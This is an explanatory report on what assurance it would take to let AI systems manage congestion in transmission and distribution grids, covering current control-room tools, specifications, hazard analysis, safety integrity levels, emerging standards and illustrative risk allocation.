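# Handing Congestion Management in Electricity Grids to AI Systems: What Assurance It Would Take

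## How grid congestion is managed today, and what AI already does

The transmission grid moves electricity over long distances at high voltage (110 kV and above in the Netherlands), and distribution grids deliver it to homes and businesses. The company that runs one of these grids is called a system operator, and its control-room staff are called operators. Much of their work is congestion management. A grid is congested when a line or transformer is overloaded, or would be after a single outage. Steps that relieve congestion are called remedial actions.

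Operators now choose most remedial actions themselves, using forecasts and simulators. Proposals to hand this choice to software take two main forms. In case A, an agent chooses switching and changes in generation on a transmission grid. In case B, a controller limits or shifts the use of flexible devices, such as car chargers and batteries, on a distribution grid. The decision function is the part of either system that selects the action, whether or not a person then confirms it.

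### Why a line has a limit, and what the N-1 criterion demands

Electric current heats the equipment that carries it. As an overhead line warms, it expands and sags, eventually coming too close to the trees or road below. At higher temperatures, the metal permanently loses strength. In transformers and buried cables, heat ages the insulation. Engineers therefore give each element a thermal rating, which limits how much current it may carry. A line's actual limit changes with the weather because wind cools it, so some operators now measure conditions on the line and adjust its rating accordingly. The French energy regulator, CRE, reported in December 2025 that the number of high-voltage lines with such dynamic ratings had doubled over 2023 and 2024.

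RTE (2025), the French transmission system operator, points out that an electricity grid cannot tolerate overload the way a road network can. Traffic on a crowded road slows down but keeps moving, whereas power cannot queue.

Nobody can send electricity down a chosen line. It spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (roughly, opposition to alternating current). Suppose two parallel lines are rated at 100 MW each, and the second has twice the impedance of the first. Power divides between them two to one, so when the first line reaches 100 MW, the second carries only 50 MW. The pair is then full at 150 MW, and nobody can use the remaining 50 MW of capacity without changing the network. Power also spreads across borders in this way. Loop flows are power that passes through one market zone's grid on its way between places in a neighbouring zone. TenneT,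 the Dutch transmission system operator, has asked for an exemption from the European minimum for cross-border trading capacity on the ground that it does not control the loop flows through its grid.

Besides keeping lines within their thermal limits in normal operation, operators must meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 240 MW, so each is at 80% of its rating. If one trips, the other two rise to 120%. To meet the criterion, operators must in advance limit the transfer to 200 MW, about 67 MW per line, even though no line is overloaded at 240 MW. For *n* identical parallel lines of rating *R*, the secure transfer is (*n* − 1)*R*.

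However, a conductor takes some minutes to heat up. If something can reliably take 40 MW off the lines within that time, a system operator may be able to leave the 240 MW in place and act only after a fault. Engineers call this a curative action, as opposed to a preventive one. It gives the grid 40 MW more useful capacity, but if the action fails, the two lines stay at 120%.

### Remedial actions, their price and their lead time

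*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) divides a transmission operator's options for managing congestion into cheap measures on the grid itself and more expensive ones that go through the market.

The main grid measure is the topology action, a change in how lines and busbars are connected. Busbars are the thick conductors in a substation where its lines meet. When the coupler between two busbars is closed, all the lines meet at one electrical point. When an operator opens the coupler, the lines split into two groups and power takes different paths through the network, without any change in generation. This burns no fuel and requires no payment. It is also quick if the switch can be operated remotely, but some switches still need a person on site.

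Optimising grid topology is hard because there are so many possible configurations. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, counted them for part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with only seven controllable substations. Changing one substation gives about 200 valid configurations, changing two gives about 15,000 and changing three gives about 600,000. At one second per simulation, checking all 600,000 would take about a week, and the results would apply to only a single moment of the day. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, still regard real-time topology optimisation as impractical for system operators. They propose choosing a small set of good busbar layouts in advance, to suit different combinations of wind and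 demand.

Redispatch means raising generation in one place and lowering it in another to relieve a line. In the three-line example, a power station at the sending end would reduce its output by 40 MW and another at the receiving end would increase its output by the same amount. A plant already running can respond fairly fast, but a cold one can take hours to start (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020, *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*), so the operator must sometimes commit to starting one before knowing whether the congestion will appear. Countertrading has a similar effect through the market, with the system operator buying and selling electricity across a zone border to counter the flow.

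Curtailment, an order to a wind or solar farm to produce less, works quickly where the farm can be controlled remotely. The owner usually receives compensation. Many small installations can't be controlled this way. According to CRE, solar capacity on the low-voltage grid of Enedis, the main French distribution operator, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024. CRE warned that in some areas the plants Enedis and RTE can control are no longer enough to clear the congestion. A better algorithm won't remove this obstacle to case B.

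The last option is flexibility, the ability of consumers, batteries and small generators to change how much power they use or supply, on request or for payment. Some of it is agreed as part of the grid connection. French renewable producers can accept a connection that limits their output at times, by no more than 5% of their annual production. In 2024, 15 installations connected this way, saving €8.4 million in connection costs. Otherwise the system operator buys flexibility through tenders or on day-ahead and intraday markets. Volumes are small so far. CRE calls the French amounts contracted and activated for local congestion "very low", and 59 MW that RTE contracted in 2024 will not be available until 2029. The Dutch competition authority has made binding arrangements requiring seven system operators to use more congestion management and more flexible contracts this year (ACM, 2026).

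Germany publishes the fullest accounts of congestion management. The figures below come from *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) and *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026), both by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

| Germany | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All congestion measures (GWh) | 30,318 | 30,319 | 8,248 |
| of which renewable curtailment (GWh) | 9,389 | 9,379 | 2,215 |
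| Share of that curtailment due to distribution-grid congestion | 26% | 35% | 34% |
| Total cost (€ million, provisional for 2025 and 2026) | 2,954 | 3,071 | 784 |

The total volume adds reductions and increases together, so an hour of the 40 MW redispatch above would count as 80 MWh. Dividing the 2025 cost by the 2025 volume gives about €101 per MWh, or roughly €8,100 for that hour. That is a high estimate of the cost of one more action, because €952 million of the bill pays mainly for keeping reserve power stations available, whether or not they are used. Without that amount, the hour costs about €5,600. A topology action that did the same job would cost next to nothing, which explains most of the interest in case A. The third row of the table shows that a growing part of the problem is now in the distribution grids, which helps explain the interest in case B.

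The cost of congestion management will probably rise. In their mandatory annual forecast, which Bundesnetzagentur (2026) published in June, German transmission operators expect total costs of €4.6 billion in 2027 and €4.9 billion a year from 2029 to 2031, with considerable uncertainty from weather and fuel prices. Costs are far lower in France, where RTE redispatched nearly 2 TWh in 2024 for around €150 million, mostly to keep cross-border exchanges working. RTE expects up to 8 TWh and €500 million by 2035.

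### From the day-ahead forecast to real time

At TenneT, operators use the grid model and power forecasts to check, the evening before, whether the next day's currents and voltages will stay within limits. They check first with the grid intact (N-0) and then with each single outage in turn, and repeat the check during the day as new forecasts arrive. At RTE, as Marot and colleagues described it in 2020, the intraday forecasts ran a few hours ahead in five-minute steps, and operators explored remedies mostly by hand. They entered a remedial action in the simulator, saw whether it cleared the overload, and then tried another. They relied mainly on experience to decide which actions were worth trying.

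Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked and found a trade-off between time and certainty. As real time approaches, forecasts improve but operators have less time to decide. A day ahead, they compare scenarios, but it is too early to commit to a plan. During the day, they want a set of staggered plans that they can adopt as conditions tighten. In real time, they quickly need a single plan.

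Lead times also affect which action an operator chooses. An operator can delay a switching action until the forecast is more reliable, but has to order a cold power station to start while the forecast is still poor. Cheap, quick actions therefore have an advantage besides their low price, because they let the operator wait for a better forecast.

After an unplanned outage, the operator has to make the grid secure again. Suppose the three lines carry a secure 200 MW and one trips. The other two now carry 100 MW each, which is exactly their rating, so neither is overloaded, as the criterion requires. But the grid must also survive the next loss, and with two lines left the secure transfer is only 100 MW. The operator has to find another 100 MW of relief quickly. Carrying out the chosen action can still mean telephoning a colleague with an instruction to operate a particular switch.

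Distribution operators follow a similar sequence with different steps. The Dutch company Alliander (2026) first uses tariffs and alternative connection rights to draw customers away from busy hours, then activates congestion management on the day-ahead and intraday markets. If that falls short, it curtails customers in real time as an emergency measure. Its software forecasts load, determines the topology and the limits, checks for overloads, and works out and verifies a solution.

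### Rules, optimisation and learned policies

Grids have relied on automation for decades, and most of it does not use machine learning. The kinds of automation differ in where their behaviour comes from.

In rule-based automation, an engineer writes the decision rule. For example, a protection relay opens a breaker when the current passes a set value for a set time, and anyone can read the setting and predict the result. In mathematical optimisation, the engineer writes a model of the grid, a list of limits and a quantity to minimise, such as cost, and a solver finds the best action for each situation. The answer may surprise people, but they can check it against the model and the limits. A learned policy is a decision function whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Nobody writes its rule, which is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network.

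Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a policy for congestion. The program being trained, called the agent, operates a simulated grid. At each step it receives an observation (line loadings, generation, demand, switch positions), picks an action, and gets a number called the reward, which might be high when lines have room to spare and sharply negative after a blackout. The policy is the function from observations to actions. Training runs through many simulated days and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually written E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Because the sum covers the whole period, the agent can learn to accept a slightly worse grid at ten o'clock to avoid trouble at noon. After training, the policy produces an action almost at once, without searching 600,000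 configurations. However, it has learned only from the simulator and the reward, so it has not learned to account for anything they leave out.

Looking ahead can help a controller clear overloads. In Viebahn and Naglic's Dutch example, which covered one simulated future day in one small area, a simple controller that chose the best single change at each moment could not clear all the overloads, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning did so by reconfiguring two or three substations in sequence. The strongest agents in such simulations tend to combine learned and conventional methods. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) paired a learned topology agent with a conventional redispatch optimiser, and the combination won the 2022 round of a competition that RTE started for controllers of simulated grids.

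Viebahn and colleagues (2022) use "AI" for everything from brute-force search and expert rules to machine learning, which is normal usage in computer science. A control-room tool can therefore be called "AI-based" even if it contains no learned policy.

### What control rooms use by late 2026

The best-documented example is TenneT's GridOptions tool, which recommends topology actions for the coming day but does not carry them out. Viebahn (2025) counts it among the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in full in *GridOptions Tool*. That version covers nine substations in a congested part of the 110 kV grid.

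The software first excludes topologies with more than three open couplers and those in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid. For every remaining topology and every time step, it calculates the flows with the grid intact and after each single outage. It uses the DC approximation, a simplified load flow that leaves out voltage and runs very fast. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits for many consecutive hours, then treats the day as a route-finding problem. Each point is a topology at a given time, and each step to the next time carries a penalty based on line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the schedule with the lowest total penalty. Since nobody can say exactly how to weigh line loading against switching, the software repeats the search with many random weightings, groups the results by the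 substations involved, and keeps 20 to 30 schedules that differ from one another. Finally, the simulator that TenneT already uses for operations runs a full AC load flow on these schedules, and the operator sees them side by side in a dashboard.

In TenneT's first deployment, only the final simulation and the display run daily. The full calculation took too long to run every day, and operators could not absorb a fresh set of unfamiliar schedules each evening, since they have to understand a plan before they use it. Where it is feasible, they prefer the simplest plan, with every coupler closed. The search therefore runs offline on historical days and produces a fixed shortlist, which the developers revise perhaps monthly after going through new entries with the operators. Bastianel and colleagues recommend a similar approach on theoretical grounds.

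Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple schedules often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. These are early results from the developers, who left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. The division of labour between tool and operator had not changed by 2026. Koster and colleagues describe information as still flowing only from the tool to the operator, and treat a two-way exchange as something to design.

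RTE's work on an assistant is also limited to advising operators. In 2020, Marot and colleagues proposed a single interface that would rank the operator's tasks and suggest remedies, and they argued that people must remain responsible for such a critical system. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) presents InteractiveAI, an open-source assistant platform that RTE helped build to support operators' decisions. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, stated in February that its code was still being tested and that it planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April. RTE also seems interested in language models. Its internship advertisement, *Stage*, describes an assistant that would load a grid situation, find the constraint, test remedies in a simulator and make a recommendation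 to an operator, though an advertisement shows little beyond what the company wants to try.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) presents an optimiser that operational planners at two European transmission operators are now testing. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, developed multi-agent reinforcement learning alongside three other approaches, and for now its results serve mainly as decision support. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) introduces Fraunhofer's GridCompanion, a control-room assistant that simplifies analysis and is designed not to interfere with grid operation. The British system operator, NESO, compared topology optimisers across the industry and found that a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of adding machine learning. It also found that the tools were not integrated with the systems control rooms use to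 monitor and switch the grid, so they could not act on the grid themselves.

RTE's zonal controllers, known by the French acronym NAZA, do act on congestion without an operator's approval, though they don't use machine learning. Each monitors an area of about ten substations and temporarily cuts renewable output when lines there would overload. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes the method as model predictive control, a form of optimisation. The controller uses a model of its area to calculate the best series of adjustments over a short horizon, applies the first, takes new measurements and repeats the process. It acts within seconds. Below it are the protection relays, which react in milliseconds, and above it is the control centre, which gives it set-points. RTE had 3 of these controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, and CRE's schedule calls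 for another 10 in each of 2025 and 2026 and another 15 in each of 2027 and 2028. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) reports that RTE has also tested a congestion function within NAZA during Ringo, its storage experiment. A learned policy would need to outperform NAZA to justify replacing it, because NAZA already has the authority to act and engineers can inspect its model.

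On distribution grids, the closest French counterpart to case B is at an earlier stage. Enedis is developing a management system to help its regional control centres handle constraints and choose the right measure, including flexibility. CRE describes the system as an aid to those centres and expects the first roll-out in the first half of 2027. In a separate project, Reflex, Enedis plans the grid on the assumption that curtailment and local flexibility will cover the rare peaks. Reflex ran at 10 substations until 2024 and is due to reach 100 transformers by January 2028. CRE finds that Enedis uses artificial intelligence mostly to spot faulty cables and ageing equipment, and judges that there are still few sufficiently mature applications.

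None of these congestion tools is a learned policy that acts without confirmation, although system operators do not publish everything they run, and a small one could exist without a public description. The closest documented example handles balancing instead of congestion. The Optimizer Autopilot at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, without an operator confirming each step. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, it began as a recommendation tool that operators hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, then switched to full automation between January and May 2025. Steiner, writing on Swissgrid's own blog, calls the tool AI but does not explain how it makes its choices, so it is unclear how much of it is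 learned. Mistakes in balancing are also usually less serious. A poor choice mostly costs money or leaves an imbalance that the next activation can correct, whereas a poor switching decision can leave a particular line unable to withstand the next fault, with no visible sign of a problem until that fault occurs.

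## Defining the function to be transferred and how safe it must be

Before anyone can judge whether a decision function is safe, the system operator has to write down what it may do, in which conditions and how quickly, and what takes over when it fails. A human operator told to "relieve that line" knows from training and experience what the instruction leaves out, such as which switches to leave alone during maintenance, but software has only what its developers wrote into it or what it learned in training.

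The system operator also has to decide which part of the job to hand over. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI decision system for power grids, railways or air traffic into eight functions. These include working out the current situation, anticipating events, assisting with the decision and monitoring the AI's own behaviour. The framework, which has co-authors from TenneT and RTE, is meant for software that supports people rather than replacing them, but the division is also useful for a transfer. A system operator can hand over the choice of action and keep the monitoring separate. If one program assesses the grid, chooses the action and reports on its own performance, a single error can affect all three.

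### Writing the specification

The list of permitted actions should be closed, so that the function can do nothing the list omits. Such limits can sometimes make an AI component harmless whatever it does, for example when it tunes a setting within a range where every value is safe. This point comes from NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. Limits alone can rarely make congestion management safe. A topology that is secure at noon may overload a line at six, and case B needs a controller only where unrestrained charging would overload something, so some of the controller's possible outputs are unsafe.

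The operating envelope is the set of grid conditions in which the decision function is allowed to act. A simple envelope gives a range for each quantity, such as line loading or temperature. NCC Group considers ranges insufficient for a learned component, because such a component tends to perform better in situations that were common in its training data. The envelope should therefore also describe how often different conditions occur. For example, a policy might be trained on 2021 data from Enedis's low-voltage grid, before solar capacity there doubled. Each reading in 2024 might still fall within the old range, but power would routinely flow back up the grid on sunny afternoons, which would have been unusual in the training data.

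The time allowed depends on the equipment. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) defines the "process safety time" as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. For an overloaded line, this is the time the conductor takes to become too hot. Suppose this takes ten minutes. If fresh measurements take one minute, choosing and checking an action takes another, and remote switching takes two, six minutes remain for a person to consider the action and for the fallback to work. If someone has to operate the switch on site, the action can't be curative, however good the algorithm is.

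The fallback is whatever takes over when the decision function fails, leaves its envelope or has its action blocked. In many machines, the fallback can be to switch off. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives switching off the power as an example of a fail-safe action. But switching off a congestion controller leaves the power flowing and the lines overloaded, so the fallback has to be another action, or a person with enough time left to take one. In case B, lifting all the limits when the controller fails could start every waiting car charger at once.

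The last entry is the level of authority, of which there are four:

- Recommend: the function proposes an action and the operator carries it out.
- Act after confirmation: the function carries out the action once the operator approves it.
- Act unless vetoed: the function announces the action, waits for a set time and then carries it out unless the operator stops it.
- Act alone: the function carries out the action without giving anyone a chance to stop it first.

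If the AI system needs an operator's confirmation before it acts, an operator who is busy elsewhere blocks every action, including good ones, whereas under a veto rule the same operator lets every action through. The choice between the two rules should therefore depend on whether a missed action or a wrong one would do more harm in the time available.

NCC Group uses a slightly different scale, running from information and advice to limited control and full autonomy, based on both how much the system can do and who approves its actions. The recommend and confirmation levels both count as advice. A function that acts alone may count as limited control if it can only change a single setting within fixed bounds, but an agent that plans long sequences of switching and redispatch across a whole grid is fully autonomous. NCC Group recommends developing assurance techniques for everything up to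 limited control before attempting full autonomy, which is a reason to start case A with a small area and a short list of actions.

The table fills in a specification for both cases. All the figures are illustrative, though the limits on case A's switching resemble those of TenneT's GridOptions tool.

| | Case A: transmission switching and redispatch | Case B: distribution flexibility |
|---|---|---|
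| Permitted actions | Open or close couplers in nine listed substations, with no more than three open at once; redispatch up to 40 MW between named plants | Lower the power of contracted chargers to an agreed minimum; charge or discharge contracted batteries |
| Operating envelope | At most one line in the area out of service; measurements under a minute old; flows and weather common in the training data | Normal network layout; readings from at least 90% of transformers; no large growth in solar panels or chargers since the last review |
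| Time allowed | Six minutes from fault to completed action, including two minutes for a veto | Five minutes from detecting an overload to reducing the load |
| Fallback | Stop switching and sound an alarm; the operator uses the remaining four minutes to send a prepared order to cut generation | Each device keeps to a limit stored in its own memory; limits later lift at staggered times |
| Level of authority | Act unless vetoed | Act alone, within contract limits |

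Case B has the higher level of authority because nobody could confirm thousands of adjustments one by one. Each adjustment is small, but a single fault in the controller could affect all of them at once.

### A short hazard analysis

A hazard analysis identifies how a function can go wrong and what the consequences would be. One common method applies guide words to every output. The list from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial automation equipment, includes "late", "reverse" and "other than". Applying this method to a congestion function gives five main types of failure.

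A wrong action can do harm that nobody sees at the time. In the earlier example, three parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, securely carry 200 MW between them. If the case A agent switches a coupler so that one line no longer connects the two ends, the other two carry 100 MW each and neither is overloaded. But if one of them then trips, the last line would have to carry twice its rating. Protection would disconnect it, and the receiving area would lose its supply unless it had another connection. Redispatch in the wrong direction can be just as hard to notice, because an extra 40 MW across the three intact lines would break the N-1 criterion without overloading any of them. In case B, a controller that limits chargers on the wrong street gives some drivers less charge without relieving the overloaded cable. A fuse may then cut off the street that cable supplies, which is far less serious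 than losing a region.

The harm from a late action depends on how quickly the equipment heats up. If operators have left 240 MW on the three lines and the agent's curative action comes too late, a second line may sag too far or trip as well, leaving one line to carry everything. A distribution transformer heats more slowly, so a delay of a few minutes in case B mostly uses up some insulation life, though this loss accumulates with repeated delays.

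Failing to act when needed leads to the same overloads and is harder to notice. Doing nothing is usually right, so a crashed function can look exactly like one that has found no problem. The specification should therefore require a regular signal that the function has assessed the grid and found no action necessary. In case B, losing a communication link on a cold evening would let the load rise uncontrolled. The consequence is worse where planners have relied on the controller, as Enedis does in its Reflex project, because the grid has no spare capacity to absorb the peak.

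Oscillating actions are a known weakness of learned components. NCC Group notes that slight noise in the input can make their output jump back and forth even though the true signal is steady. In case A, a line whose loading hovers around a threshold could make the agent open and close the same coupler every few minutes. This wears out the switch and keeps changing the flows that neighbouring operators are planning around. In case B, suppose 200 chargers of 7 kW each share a transformer with room for 700 kW of charging. With all of them on, they draw 1,400 kW, so the controller turns them all off. The next reading shows plenty of room, so it turns them all back on. The load swings by 1,400 kW at every step and never settles at the 700 kW the transformer could carry. A minimum time between changes and a limit on the size of each change would prevent most of this oscillation.

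An agent can also act correctly on wrong information about the grid. Suppose a faulty signal shows one of the three lines as connected when it isn't. The agent sees 200 MW on three lines, correctly concludes that this would be secure, and does nothing. In reality, the two connected lines are at their limit, and the next fault could cut off the area. In case B, an outdated record may place a house on the wrong cable, so the controller relieves one cable while another overheats, and its display shows a success. Improving the policy would not prevent these failures, because its actions were already correct for the information it had.

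Human intervention can create a hazard. NCC Group observes that an autonomous system may start a good plan with a step so unconventional that someone mistakes it for a fault and intervenes. If an operator stopped a switching sequence like the one in the Dutch simulation after its first step, the grid could end up in a state that neither the agent nor the operator would have chosen. The specification for case A should therefore require every intermediate state to be secure, even if this rules out some good plans.

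### Deterministic rules and failure rates

The N-1 criterion is deterministic, giving every outage on its list equal weight whether the line trips every year or once in fifty years. This makes it a convenient requirement for a decision function, because a simulator can test every proposed action against the same list and report a pass or fail.

However, the criterion does not limit how often the function itself may fail. When operators rely on the agent for a curative action, the tripped line counts as the single outage. The agent's failure to respond is a second event, which the criterion doesn't cover. A line-by-line list of single outages also suits Case B poorly, because one bad software update to a controller of 10,000 chargers at 7 kW each can shift 70 MW. A cautious planner would treat the whole controller as one element whose failure the grid must survive.

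IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, addresses how often protection may fail. Brown, who worked at the British Health and Safety Executive, explains the method in the 1998 edition. Engineers estimate how often a hazardous event would occur without protection and decide how often they can tolerate it. The ratio of the two is the risk reduction that the protective measures must provide. If an event would occur once a year and is tolerable once in 1,000 years, the protection may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

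The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. PR electronics, another equipment maker, gives the bands as follows.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
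| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The left-hand column of probabilities applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A congestion function makes decisions all day, so its target would be a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Brown adds a rule that matters for learned policies, which is that nobody may claim a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it follows the standard. This stops engineers from justifying weaker protection by claiming that the controller is implausibly reliable.

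The standard does not set a tolerable level of risk. Brown lists regulators' guidance, the law, expert advice and the views of the people exposed as bases for choosing one. The standard mainly addresses harm to people, property and the environment, so a system operator that uses it to limit power cuts is applying the method outside its main purpose. Whether the law treats the function as a safety component is a separate question.

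### Why a learned policy is hard to specify and analyse

NCC Group's study for ONR explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. The study is advice to the regulator, not ONR policy, but it gives the reasoning in more detail than most grid publications do.

Normal safety engineering starts from a complete specification, which gives the correct behaviour for every input. Developers usually turn to AI because they can't write one. If they could, they could probably program the function directly. With a learned component, the training data takes the place of the specification, and nobody can easily tell whether the data reflects what the designers wanted. What counts as a failure also becomes unclear, since the component may meet its loosely worded goal in a way nobody intended.

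Engineers normally begin a hazard analysis by listing the ways each component can fail, then trace the effects through the system. They can't make such a list for a trained network because they can't characterise which inputs will produce a bad output. Testing only partly makes up for this, since good results on two similar inputs do not guarantee a good result on one that lies between them. Repairs are also unpredictable. Retraining to remove one error changes the network's behaviour on all inputs and may introduce new errors on inputs very different from the one that failed.

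NCC Group concludes that confidence in the AI component alone will very probably not be enough, and that the safety argument must cover the whole system around it. For each hazard, the argument can be that the system tolerates the AI's failure, that other parts of the system prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds.

The specification problem is less severe for grid congestion than for many other uses of AI, such as detecting pedestrians in photographs, where no formula can determine the right answer. A system operator can use a load-flow calculation to check quickly whether a given topology keeps every line within its limits, even though finding a good action among so many configurations is hard. The operator can therefore define safety quite precisely and leave the choice of the best action to the learned policy. The check still depends on an accurate model of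 the grid, and it does little to show whether an action that is safe now will leave the operator without good options three hours later.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Established functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. Technical report 5469, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, was a first attempt to address this. It describes methods but sets no binding requirements. The report (in the Bureau of Indian Standards version) classifies AI in two ways. One is by usage level, from A1 to D, which describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. At A1, the AI can make automated decisions within a safety system. At C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At D, the AI is separated from the safety function so that it cannot affect it.

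Technology classes describe how well engineers can assure the AI itself. Existing standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models probably fall into class II or III. For every usage level except D, the example classification requires training to end before deployment, which rules out a policy that keeps learning on the live grid.

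The assurance that a learned policy for case A needs depends on the design around it. The policy would probably be at level A1 if preventing dangerous overloads depended on it. If a conventional check prevented them instead, the policy could be at level C, because its bad proposals would only affect how often the check had to intervene.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part, describes requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, as ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* records.

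A third edition of IEC 61508 is also being prepared. In the draft of its first part, which BSI published for comment, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The second part is further along. *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, from the Albanian standards directorate (DPS), shows the final text reaching the approval stage on 29 May 2026, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* gives 13 November as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. Until then, a system operator that wants to use a learned policy in a safety function has a descriptive report and some drafts to work from, and would have to agree the details with its regulator.

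### Dividing up the risk: an illustrative example

The following allocation shows how a target for the whole function becomes a target for the learned policy. The figures are illustrative.

Suppose society can tolerate one loss of supply caused by the function every 100 years, or 0.01 a year. A runtime check, a separate program that simulates each proposed action and blocks it if limits would be broken, stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions. Its probability of failing when needed is therefore 0.01. In Brown's formula, the frequency of the event with protection equals the frequency without protection multiplied by the probability that the protection fails:

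0.01 per year = (dangerous proposals per year) × 0.01

The learned policy may therefore propose one dangerous action a year, a chance of about 1.1 in 10,000 in any given hour.

The target of one dangerous decision a year is modest. It is more than ten times higher than the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for an ordinary control system, so the policy needs no safety integrity level (SIL) of its own. The safety claim rests on the check, whose failure probability of 1 in 100 puts it at the strict end of SIL 1. The target looks much harder to meet when expressed per decision, since a policy that decides every five minutes may make only one dangerous decision in about 105,000. Most of these will be easy decisions to do nothing, though, so whether the policy meets the target depends on the difficult ones.

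The calculation assumes that every dangerous action that gets past the check causes a loss of supply. This is pessimistic for many switching errors, which do harm only if a line trips before someone corrects them. But the calculation also leaves out missed and late actions, which the check can't prevent. If half of the tolerable risk is allocated to these, the policy can be allowed to propose at most one dangerous action every two years. Losses of supply from missed and late actions must then stay below one in 200 years, and only the fallback and the alarms can prevent them.

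The result also depends on the policy and the check failing independently. Suppose both read the same measurements, and wrong measurements cause a share *s* of the policy's dangerous proposals. The check sees the same false picture and approves all of these. It still stops 99% of the others. With one dangerous proposal a year, the yearly number that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01

If *s* is 1%, the result is about 0.02, or one loss of supply every 50 years, which is twice the tolerable rate. At 10%, it is one about every nine years, and at 50%, one every two years. If every dangerous proposal comes from wrong measurements, the check prevents no losses, and one occurs every year.

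Improving the check hardly helps, because with *s* at 10%, even a check that made no mistakes of its own would leave one loss of supply every ten years. The original check would meet the target again only if the policy made a dangerous proposal no more than once in about 11 years, or if the check had its own source of information. The ISO/IEC report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted lists different sensors, training data and development teams among the ways to make redundant parts fail independently. According to Genorma, the third edition of IEC 61508-2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several protections.

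Using a different simulator for the check is therefore not enough if both programs take their switch positions from the same grid model. For case A, the check could compare the reported switch positions with the power measured on each line, since a line that carries no power is probably not connected. Case B has fewer measurements to compare, so its check may be harder to make independent, even though each of its errors usually does less damage.

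### Do failure rates suit learned policies?

Engineers disagree about whether a failure rate such as "one dangerous proposal a year" is meaningful for a learned policy. Unlike a relay, which wears out and fails at roughly random times, a trained policy normally gives the same output for the same input, so it will fail on certain grid situations every time and never on others. Its failure rate is the rate at which the grid produces the situations it fails on, and this changes with the weather, the season and each new solar farm.

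The risk can be much higher at some times than the yearly average. Suppose the one dangerous proposal a year always comes in the 100 most stressed hours, such as storms with several lines already out, when the grid has the least room for error. The rate in those hours is then 1 in 100 per hour, nearly 90 times the yearly average. If the check is also weaker in those hours and stops only 90 of 100 dangerous proposals, the expected frequency of supply loss rises from once in 100 years to once in ten, even with perfect measurements.

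Critics can also point out that conventional software usually meets its safety level through the way it is developed, without anyone measuring a failure rate of one in ten million hours. As Brown describes, the level determines which methods developers must use to avoid and control systematic faults. British nuclear practice similarly combines evidence of excellent development with an independent assessment of the finished system. NCC Group finds both kinds of evidence weaker for AI, because nobody has established which development practices reliably keep errors out of a trained model and independent assessors can do little except test it. A SIL for a learned policy would then lack the engineering evidence that normally supports it.

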